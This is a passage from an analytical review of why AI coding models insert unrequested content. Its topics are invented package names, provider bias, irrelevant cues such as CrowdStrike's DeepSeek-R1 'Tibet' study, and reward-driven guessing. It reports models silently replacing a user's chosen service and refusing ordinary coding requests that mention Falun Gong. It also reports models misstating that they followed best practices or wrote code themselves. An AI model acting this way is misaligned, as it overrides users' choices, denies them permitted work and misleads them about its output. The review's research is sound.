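It can be hard to tell which explanation applies to a particular name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that suggests installing `google-protobuf` for Python, where the correct package is `protobuf`. The model may have turned the module's name into a package name, since the import line begins with `google.protobuf`. It may instead have mixed up Python and JavaScript, because npm has a JavaScript package called `google-protobuf`.

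The data do allow some of the causes to be measured:

- **Module names.** Churilov removed between 144 and 207 correct import names per model, and Python still had a higher rate than JavaScript for all five. Module names therefore don't explain the whole difference. They may explain some of what is left, because his table of known mismatches covers only about 1,157 names and the problem mostly affects Python.
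- **Mixed-up languages.** In the 2024 study, 8.7% of the invented Python names were real npm packages. Some of these matches must be chance, since npm has millions of names.
- **Deleted packages.** Only 0.17% of the invented Python names in that study had belonged to packages that PyPI no longer held.

The data can't show whether invented names come from overextended conventions or from informal names, because both would lead several models to the same mistake. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 different names, and 344 of these came from both models, a far larger overlap than for any other pair. Churilov can't tell whether the overlap reflects shared training text or similar naming habits. Searching a public training set for the names would help distinguish these causes. A name found in old tutorials probably came from them, while a name missing from the training set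 was more likely built from a pattern.

Training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance is likely part of the reason a model writes a doubtful package name when it could say that it knows of no suitable one. Random token selection is not the main reason. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted four models to their more probable tokens, the rate of invention rose slightly, so an invented name is often the model's first choice. Three of the four models could also identify their own inventions more than 75% of the time when asked directly whether a package was valid.

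### Who registers invented names

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The next day he published the list by mistake in the project's public code repository, where it stayed until November. He then used the mistake as a natural experiment to study registration. If publishing such a list attracts attackers, the published names should have been registered more often than similar unpublished ones.

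There was no sign that publishing the invented names led people to register them. In the main comparison, nobody had registered any of 87 published names, while 2 of 101 unpublished names had been registered. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5. This rules out a large increase but not a doubling from 1% to 2%. It is also unclear how many people saw the list, though one archived copy had 20 downloads.

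About 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) had an owner within roughly six months. Churilov could establish that one was malicious, because npm had removed the package and a public database had recorded it as malware. Two others were empty, and he did not inspect the remaining 22.

The 1% figure doesn't show that attackers are registering names because models suggested them. Plausible names also attract honest developers, and researchers sometimes reserve names to keep attackers out. Churilov compared published inventions with unpublished ones, all of which came from models. A set of equally plausible names that no model had suggested would show how many registrations to expect by chance.

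There is better evidence that models point users towards dangerous names. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the test. npm had already replaced 13 of these packages with its own harmless placeholders, so an attacker can't simply take those names again. PyPI had removed the other ten.

These studies also did not count how many people had installed a malicious package because a model suggested it. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher published a package under an invented name, and other people downloaded it and built it into their projects. So users do install such packages, but how often they are harmed is unknown.

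### Defences that change what the model writes

Several research groups have tried to stop models from inventing package names. Two small open models, both several years old, have had the widest range of tests. This table gives the share of each model's package mentions that were invented.

| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| The model checks its own answer | 13.0% | 25.5% |
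| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Further training on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Constraints while the model writes | 0% | 0% |

Spracklen and colleagues measured the first three defences, and Liu and colleagues measured the last. *Retrieval* means searching a database of real packages and adding the closest matches to the prompt. It helps only if the search finds suitable packages. Across eight small models and four languages, Djire and colleagues found that it cut the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. For JavaScript, however, the rate rose for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 points. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm database or the search settings.

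Further training was much better at reducing invented packages, but it damaged the models' other abilities. DeepSeek Coder went from solving 51.4% of programming problems to solving 25.3%.

Constraints work at the moment when the model picks each token. Suppose $L$ is the list of valid names and $s$ is the part of a name that the model has written so far. Liu and colleagues' program, PackMonitor, changes the probability of the next token $t$ to

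$$P'(t\mid s)\;\propto\;P(t\mid s)\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[\,s\,t\text{ begins at least one name in }L\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if some valid name starts with the text so far plus the new token, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore cannot complete a name that is not on the list. Generating an answer with this check takes only 1.07 to 1.28 times as long as without it.

PackMonitor's 0% guarantee covers only names that follow `pip install`. It does not cover the files in which projects list their packages, and Liu and colleagues did not test PackMonitor with coding agents. PackMonitor also makes the model name an existing package even when none fits the task, and that package could be irrelevant or a malicious lookalike. The models solved as many programming problems with PackMonitor as without it, but those problems rarely require installing anything, so the result is weak evidence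 that the substituted packages were suitable.

### Why a registry lookup is not enough

The simplest defence is to look up each name before installing it. A lookup reliably identifies names that nobody has registered, but these are harmless because trying to install them only produces an error. By Churilov's figures, a lookup six months later would have flagged about 99% of the invented names and passed the 1% that had become real packages, including any malicious ones.

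Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call this the illusion of verification. If an attacker registers a name, any list of valid names copied from the registry afterwards will include it, so retrieval and PackMonitor have the same weakness. Checking the package's page may not help either, because an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a realistic GitHub project.

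Some tools therefore look for signs that a registered package is suspicious. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combined a lookup with a classifier that examines a package's name and registry record. They ran it on code from a small Llama model, with a larger one as a backup, and 76% of 300 prompts ended with no flagged package. A hand-written rule did as well as the classifier by checking only whether the registry listed a maintainer and whether the package linked to GitHub. But the test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub link.

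Raj and Sahu also report that 90 of their 179 flags were for names already on PyPI. At least 54 of those 90 were for names like `pil` and `faiss`, which match the correct import names of well-known packages. The tool probably flagged a lot of correct code by mistake, as Churilov's earlier versions did. The researchers did not establish that any of these names already on PyPI belonged to a malicious package.

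Hillah and colleagues' detector estimates the probability that a package is a problem instead of giving a yes or no. It flagged two recently registered packages that had no listed author and had passed a plain lookup, and it put the chance of a problem at about 30% for each. Both may be legitimate new projects, so the researchers suggest that a person review such cases before anyone blocks the packages.

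A package's age may be the most useful clue. Krishna and colleagues count a package as invented if somebody first registered it after the model's training data ended, because it can't have been in that data. This rule would also catch an attacker who registers a name after seeing a model suggest it. But it would flag every new package that an agent had legitimately found by searching, and it would miss malware registered before the training data ended. Spracklen and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards: recording a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each package so that the installer rejects altered copies, scanning code automatically, and having a person verify any new package.

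### Links offered as sources for code

An invented package can come with an invented link. In Churilov's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a request for a tool to draw database diagrams with a comment that recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` and gave a link to its npm page. Neither the package nor the page exists. A link looks like evidence that somebody has checked the package, so the user may not check it.

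Some assistants also provide links as sources for the code they write. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Bing CoPilot and Google's Gemini on common programming tasks in six languages. They checked 1,520 links by hand to see whether each page was relevant to the task and whether it contained code that the assistant's answer had probably come from.

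They report that 66% of Bing CoPilot's links and 28% of Gemini's were relevant. Their breakdown by language gives about 56% and 33% if a relevant page has to contain code in the right language. Roughly 22% of Bing CoPilot's links and 31% of Gemini's didn't work or led to pages with no code, including some on the site of the picture agency Getty Images. These percentages don't measure how many links the assistants invented, because a real page can disappear or be useless.

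The assistants differed much more on the second question. Bing CoPilot gave at least one link to matching code for 115 of 175 tasks (66%), and Gemini did so for 11 of 173 (6%). Gemini often gave no links until the researchers asked for more information. When they asked for its sources instead, it often replied that it had written the code itself.

Even a good match doesn't prove where the code came from. Both assistants appear to write the code and then search for related pages, so a link may lead to a page the model never used. Several pages may also contain similar code, possibly under different licences. Bifolco and colleagues call the resulting lack of reliable sources "provenance debt". The assistants have changed a great deal since the test, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But any tool that adds links after writing the code will have the same problem.

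In one case, researchers asked Bing CoPilot for a Python script that writes output to an HTML file. The script included the address of a tutorial on GeeksforGeeks, a programming site that the request had not mentioned. The address was a clue to the code's likely source, since one of the links that came with the answer led to a page on the same site with an identical piece of code.

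## Irrelevant cues and company preferences that change the code

The weather script gets its temperatures from Skyfeed, a paid service that the user never mentioned. A model's choice of service can depend on things that should make no difference, such as a stray phrase in the prompt. This can happen when the model has learned a *spurious association*, which is a link between an output and a cue that is irrelevant to the task.

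### How to test for a spurious association

The test keeps the task fixed and changes only the cue. Let $t$ be the task, $c$ the cue and $c_0$ a neutral alternative. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if the generated code $y$ has a certain feature, such as a call to Skyfeed, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the cue is

$$\Delta(c)=P(f(y)=1\mid t,c)-P(f(y)=1\mid t,c_0)$$

If the cue is irrelevant, $\Delta(c)$ should be zero for every feature. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) uses a similar definition for models that look for security flaws. It keeps the code identical, varies the text around it, and counts any difference in the distribution of the models' verdicts as susceptibility.

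Two answers to the same task can differ by chance, so a researcher must send the task many times with each cue. Choosing a neutral wording to compare with the cue is harder, because even a tiny change in wording can alter the code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made small random changes to coding prompts. In one case they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", and DeepSeek-Coder left out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder. At most positions in a prompt, only a few of the 18 changes they tried had any effect, but overall the changes did more harm than good.

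A fair test of the word "Tibet" should compare it with similar additions, such as "Peru", and with no addition. Otherwise the test may only show that longer or odder prompts lead to slightly worse code.

### How concentrated the choices are

Language models can favor certain companies without any cue. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses of outside services, such as speech recognition, payments and weather data. They tested seven models, all now old: Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V2.5, Qwen-Plus, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

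Some of the prompts asked for a new program without naming a service. For these, Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly each model spread its choices, using the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income. If $n$ providers appear $x_1\le x_2\le\dots\le x_n$ times, and these counts add up to $N$, the index is

$$GI=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k\,(2k-n-1)$$

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and uses five providers 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times. Then

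$$GI=\frac{(-4)(2)+(-2)(3)+(0)(5)+(2)(10)+(4)(80)}{5\times100}=\frac{326}{500}\approx0.65$$

The index would be 0 if each provider appeared 20 times and 0.8 if one provider appeared in all 100 programs. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum as 1, but by their formula it is $(n-1)/n$ for $n$ providers, which approaches 1 only when $n$ is large.

The median across models and uses was 0.80. A model could score that high without giving one company a monopoly, because the list for each use included every provider that any of the seven models had chosen. The list for speech recognition, where one model scored 0.94, must have had at least 16 providers. If a list had 20, a model that divided its choices equally among four and ignored the rest would score 0.80.

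Google's services appeared in about 79% of the speech recognition programs and 90% of the translation programs, and OpenWeather's appeared in 73% of the weather programs. For file storage and user logins, no provider appeared in as many as half of the programs.

Some of this concentration may reflect convenience. The usual Python library for speech recognition is open source and comes with a default key for one of Google's services, so a short program can call that service without an account. Tutorials therefore tend to use it, and models learn from tutorials. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which would favour any service a programmer can reach through a free library.

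### When the model replaces the user's choice

The study began with a problem one of its authors had at work while writing a voice control program for a smart home. The program used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that can work with speech recognition software the author's organisation already had. The program was missing a few lines, so the author asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug it. Gemini rewrote it to use Google Speech Recognition, which the study describes as a paid service. Given the same prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo added the missing lines and kept Dragonfly.

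Zhang and colleagues gave the models programs that already used a particular service and asked them to do one of five tasks: debug the program, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove dead code. The models replaced the service in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often (3.9%), and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 least often (1.4%). Most replacements came in debugging and translation, where a model often rewrites the whole program. The rate was only 0.3% when the task was to add tests or a feature.

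Only some of these replacements look like favouritism towards large companies. Google was the most common new provider, but it accounted for just 14.9% of the replacements, and Amazon for 2.1%. When translating into Java, models often switched to tools from Apache or Spring, which are standard choices in that language. For charts and graphs, where the replacement rate was highest (12.1%), models sometimes replaced a paid service with a free library.

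At least one replacement may have been an improvement. When asked to remove dead code from an image compression program, GPT-4o deleted a call to Google's image analysis service and kept the free library that the program was already using. The deleted call had set the compression quality from a score for the picture's dominant colour, which makes little sense. GPT-4o had also written the original programs for the study, and nobody ran them to see whether they worked. Real users' code might give models fewer or different reasons to make replacements.

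Zhang and colleagues also asked 50 people with programming or research experience to judge some of the altered programs. In 87% of the votes, participants judged the model's answer an acceptable response to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues report this as 87% of participants not noticing the change, but some may have noticed the new service and not minded. Participants weren't shown unaltered answers for comparison, so it's unclear how often they would have accepted a correct one.

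The participants were more concerned when the researchers showed them the Dragonfly case and pointed out the change. Of the participants, 66% called it unnecessary, 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose, and 46% said it made the experience worse. Many people therefore care about such changes once they know about them, even if the 87% figure overstates how hard the changes are to spot.

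### Telling the model which service to keep

Zhang and colleagues tried adding instructions to the prompt. This table averages their results for the seven models.

| Added instruction | Share of responses with a replaced service |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Think step by step | 27% |
| Do not change the service | 20% |
| Use this named service | 10% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 44% |
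| Answer quickly | 44% |

The first row is 30% instead of 2% because the researchers chose the prompts differently. To save money, they used only 200 prompts with existing code, and tried to include 100 that had already triggered a replacement. The table is useful for comparing instructions, but its rates are much higher than the ordinary rate of replacement. If naming the service also cut the ordinary rate by two thirds, it would fall from 2% to about 0.7%.

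Asking for fairness raised the rate, perhaps because it prompted the model to reconsider the user's choice. Asking for a quick answer raised it just as much, although speed has nothing to do with which company's service a program should use. The study doesn't explain why this irrelevant cue had that effect.

These instructions had little effect on new programs, where there was no existing service to keep. Asking for five versions with different providers lowered the Gini index from 0.86 to 0.76, but the user then has to read five programs. Someone who already knows which service they want can name it.

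### Popularity or a preference for the model's own maker

Models might choose popular services simply because these appear most often in training data. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' choices with a report on the cloud computing market. Amazon had 32% of the market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%, but in the models' programs for cloud hosting, Amazon appeared more than 30% of the time and Azure only 2%.

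However, market share is a poor measure of what is in a model's training data, because it reflects customer spending, while models learn mostly from public code and documentation. Many Microsoft customers also write in C#, and this study covered mainly Python. The mismatch is a reason to doubt that models' choices follow the market, but not that they follow the training data.

The providers that models recommend are also a poor guide to the ones they use in code. When the researchers asked the models to rank the providers for each use, the ranking had a significant positive correlation with the models' actual choices in only 8.1% of cases. A model may therefore tell a user that one company's service is best, then write code that uses another's.

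Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google more strongly than most of the other models did, which raised the possibility that models favour their own makers. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this with newer models. They wrote 20 scenarios in which several companies, including the makers of the models, offered comparable services. They then compared ten models that had a connection to one of these companies with three that had none: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast. For model $m$ and scenario $s$, the preference is

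$$\delta_{m,s}=\hat p_{m,s}-\hat p_{\text{control},s}$$

where $\hat p_{m,s}$ is the share of the model's choices that went to its own company, and $\hat p_{\text{control},s}$ is the share that the three unconnected models gave to the same company. If everyone uses Google for a task because it is the obvious choice, the two shares cancel out. The final score is an average over the scenarios.

Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own company when they wrote a single piece of code. The preference was stronger when models worked as coding agents and built a ten-file project. The table shows the preference in percentage points for four of the models.

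| Model | Company | Single piece of code | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Below zero | +16.3 |

In one scenario, about passing messages between programs, Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's service and every other model wrote code for Google Cloud Pub/Sub. "Pub/sub" is also a general term for this kind of messaging, so the wording of the task may have pushed the other models towards Google.

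The comparison controls for popularity much better than market shares do. It can't show why the preference exists, and Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent. For example, Google's models may have trained on more of Google's documentation without anyone deciding they should recommend its products. The two Gemini models also behaved very differently on individual pieces of code, which would be odd if Google had trained both to promote its services.

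Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the models' company preferences. For agents, it reduced Nova Pro's preference from 51.0 to 10.6 points but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

Catal and colleagues also looked at whether an early choice spread through a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of its choices in four later files also went to Google, although those files did separate jobs such as translating text. The researchers think this could lock users in to one company. But a model that tends to choose Google will do so in later files whatever the first file contains, and the researchers don't compare the 90.3% with the rate in projects that started with another company's service. Using one provider throughout can also be sensible, since the user then has one account and one bill.

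Qwen 3.6 Plus chose its own developer, Alibaba, in only 4.5% of first files. In the projects where it did, 77.8% of its later choices were also Alibaba. A general preference for Alibaba doesn't easily explain this pattern. However, 4.5% is only about nine projects, and Alibaba may have been an unusually natural choice in those scenarios.

The study included no models from Anthropic. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* gave Claude Fable 5 open-ended requests that named no tool, such as "add caching", in four starter projects and identified 761 tool choices. Fable chose Stripe in all 21 cases that called for a payment service and GitHub Actions in all 55 that called for automatic building and testing. Anthropic owns neither, so a model can have strong defaults without favouring its own maker.

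Fable wrote the feature itself, without using any company's service, in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same requests. In one project it built a simple login system because a hosted service would have needed an account and keys that only the user could create. If this trend holds, newer models may commit users to fewer outside services but leave them with more code to maintain. Amplifying sells this kind of testing to companies that make developer tools, so it has an interest in showing that models' choices matter.

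Even the language of the request can change the result. Amplifying (2026) reports that the same questions about tools led to different choices when asked in English and in Chinese. Language is partly relevant here, because some American services are hard to use in China, but it would be irrelevant to a choice between two free libraries.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known test of irrelevant cues in code. The American security company gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request, for a total of 30,250 responses. The basic version described a helpful assistant that generates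 code. Others added a customer ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Taiwan", "run by Uyghurs"), or both.

With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, because 27.2 is 43% more than 19. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra vulnerable program in every 12. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only VentureBeat's phrase "up to 50% more insecure code" could easily imagine a much larger change.

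In one example, CrowdStrike asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments. The model wrote secure code when the prompt mentioned no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, the code contained hard-coded secrets and was not valid PHP, though the model claimed to have followed PayPal's best practices. The secrets were unprompted content, but many of the other weaknesses CrowdStrike counted were omissions, so the study is better evidence about cues than about added content.

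### How strong the evidence is

Each version of the system prompt had 250 responses (50 tasks, five runs each). A standard test divides the difference between two rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

$$z=\frac{0.272-0.19}{\sqrt{2\times0.231\times0.769/250}}\approx2.2$$

Here 0.231 is the average of the two rates, and 0.769 is one minus that average. If the cue had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one cue, but it tested 120 versions against the basic one, so about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A simple correction for 120 comparisons requires a $z$ of about 3.5, and the Tibet result is well below that.

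This calculation treats the 250 responses as independent, but five answers to the same task will often share the same flaw, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Both versions used the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could make the evidence stronger, but CrowdStrike's post doesn't include the results for each task.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the basic prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which reported earlier figures from CrowdStrike's research in September 2025, gives a rate of 22.8% for prompts that mention an industrial control system but no group or place. If this comes from the same data, mentioning Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance ($z$ of about 1.1).

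The same article gives a much higher rate of 42.1% for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State. The model refused 61% of requests for this group. With 250 responses, 42.1% isn't a possible result (105 would be 42.0% and 106 would be 42.4%), so CrowdStrike probably left out the refusals and calculated the rate from about 95 programs. The difference from 22.8% then has a $z$ of about 3.6, which just passes the stricter threshold. But it is relevant that the customer is a terrorist group, and many people would want a model to refuse. The higher rate may reflect half-hearted refusals more than spurious associations.

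Some coverage applied the figure for the Islamic State to other groups. Tom's Hardware's subheading says that CrowdStrike found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan, but the article gives that figure only for the Islamic State. The original *Washington Post* report, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, says that requests for the other three were only "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a public log of AI incidents compiled from press reports, repeats "nearly twice as many flaws for certain groups".

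CrowdStrike may have stronger evidence than its main example. Its list of cues implies that it combined each place or group with 12 descriptions of the customer, including no description. That gives 3,000 responses for each place or group, enough that a difference of three or four points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the combined rates or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

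Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that politics was the reason. Apart from the United States, every place or group on CrowdStrike's list is politically sensitive in China. The list lacks a neutral comparison, such as Peru or Norway, that DeepSeek's developers had no reason to care about. CrowdStrike did compare a website for a Uyghur community with one for a football fan club and found less severe flaws in the fan club's site, but it gives few numbers for that test.

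A second model decided which code was vulnerable. CrowdStrike compared its verdicts with those of one human reviewer on 85 responses and found 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between cues and wouldn't create one. But the judge might respond to the cue itself and score code differently if a comment or page title mentions Tibet. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* defines this kind of effect. Removing such words before judging would reduce the risk.

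### What could cause it

CrowdStrike says it doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have led it to associate these names with bad behaviour in general, which would be an example of emergent misalignment.

The *Washington Post* report also mentions another possible explanation, that code from places like Tibet may be scarcer or of lower quality in the training data than American code. If the missing comparison with Peru showed the same rise as Tibet, uneven data or the extra words would be a better explanation than politics.

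The refusals are easier to link to politics. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the model itself must have learned to refuse. It sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. The refusals show that a name can strongly affect what DeepSeek-R1 does, but not that the name makes its code less secure.

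### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz describes several attempts, made with a colleague, to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. They tested two of the cues and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, with a model as the judge, then tried again with simpler yes-or-no questions for the judge. According to gersonkroiz, neither version showed a noticeable difference. Neither did a test of 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that avoids the problem of a biased judge by checking code with fixed rules.

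These tests were too small to rule out an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. With 100 responses for each cue, a true rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about 28% of the time. With 282 responses, it would be significant about 64% of the time. In at least one of the tests with a model as judge, about 85% of the code counted as vulnerable even without a cue, which left little room for a rise. A commenter who read the responses agreed that the code was that insecure, so the tasks may have been harder than CrowdStrike's. The researchers say they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out details they needed.

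The failed attempt makes a large effect less likely but doesn't show that there is no effect. A better test would use CrowdStrike's 50 tasks, add several neutral places and collect a few thousand responses for each.

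## Guesses and habits that training rewards

A model can also write an unrequested line because post-training gave high scores to answers of that kind, even when the prompt has no odd cue and there is no file to copy from. These scores, called *reward signals*, can favor a made-up name over a blank and encourage habits that the developers never meant to reward.

### Why a guess beats a blank

*Hallucination* is output that presents something false or non-existent as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it persists largely because of how developers grade models. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

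Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving that answer scores $p$ points on average, while saying "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and that each error cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

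$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

Suppose the model is choosing whose name to put in the weather script's author line, and its best guess has a 5% chance of being right. Leaving the line blank scores 0 at any threshold.

| Confidence threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.05 |
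| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Most popular benchmarks correspond to the first row. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a problem in a real software project and scores only if its fix passes the project's tests. On such benchmarks, a model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a separate hallucination benchmark would do little while all the others still rewarded guessing.

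The arithmetic is correct, but it applies less directly to training, because benchmarks compare finished models and a developer can use a different scoring rule in training. Kalai and colleagues assume that developers who want high benchmark scores will end up with models that guess, which is plausible. They base this on theory and their survey of benchmarks, and did not train models under both rules to compare them.

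### Facts that appear only once

The tendency to guess begins before post-training. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model will learn to make errors in the first stage of training even if every statement in the training text is true. To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from plausible false ones. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would mistake one for the other.

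A model can get a fact right without having seen it if the fact follows a pattern, but birthdays follow none. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The link between a source file and its author is often just as arbitrary, which is one reason a model can reproduce the text of a licence perfectly but put the wrong name in it.

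The result applies to well-calibrated models, meaning that statements to which they assign a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. The first stage of training tends to produce such models. But hallucination isn't inevitable, because a program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a model toward that behavior if the scoring allowed it.

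The user's name is a harder case than a birthday because it may not be in the training data, and even if it is, the data doesn't show who is typing. Kalai and colleagues say their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose answers depend on facts outside the prompt. Applying their argument to an author line therefore extends it beyond that definition, although the expected scores are the same.

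### Where code differs from an exam

Guessing on an exam question can earn a point, but adding an author line to code can't, because automatic tests ignore comments. For the same reason, they don't penalize a false author line. A reward based only on tests therefore neither encourages a model to write author lines nor discourages it from writing them if it learned to do so from old files.

The import line in the weather script is much more like an exam question. The script needs coordinates for the city, and if the model can't remember a suitable package, importing an invented one fails the tests, and so does writing no script. A lucky guess passes, so training rewards guessing. The access key is an intermediate case. Programmers usually test such code with a stand-in for the outside service, and the stand-in will probably accept any string, including an invented key.

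Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, similarly thinks that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that may fail are useful in work such as coding a new feature. People usually notice a failed attempt when they run the program. But the same file can contain both an attempt at a feature and a made-up fact about the file's author, and a single pass-or-fail score covers both.

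A reward from a judging model could have a different effect, because the judge reads the comments. It might give a higher score to a file that looks complete because it has a header, and it can't check whether Daniel Hartwell exists. If so, the kind of training that made Qwen3-Coder-Next better at anticipating users' needs could also make it more likely to invent authors. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require the judge's scores for similar files with and without headers.

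A model writing code can also express "I don't know" by leaving a placeholder, omitting the line or asking the user. A coding agent can often do better by looking the name up in the user's Git settings. Both scoring rules reward a successful lookup. If the lookup fails, the placeholder is the best choice only under a rule that penalizes wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about models that search the web.

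### How a model recognises a name

To hold back from guessing, a model needs some internal signal of whether it knows the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million *features* replaced some of the original parts. A feature is a unit that often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming. They traced how features influenced one another on a particular prompt, then checked the result by turning groups of features up or down in the original model.

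When the researchers gave the model only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and unfamiliar names make it more active. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group, and the model answers "Basketball".

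The researchers could make the model hallucinate by turning up the known-answer features in the Batkin question. The model then named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

The signal can also go wrong without interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the familiar-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model replied that it couldn't name a paper. It apparently recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it knew one of his papers.

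The mechanism is only part of the explanation. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They say their tracing method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

None of these prompts involved code, but the results suggest two explanations for unprompted content. An author line in the middle of a file looks more like the bare Batkin sentence than the Batkin question, so the habit of declining may be weaker there. And when a model invents a package in a well-known family, the familiar family name may prompt an answer whether or not the model has information about that package, as in the Karpathy mistake. The same tracing method could test both explanations.

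### How often current models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines the hallucination rate as

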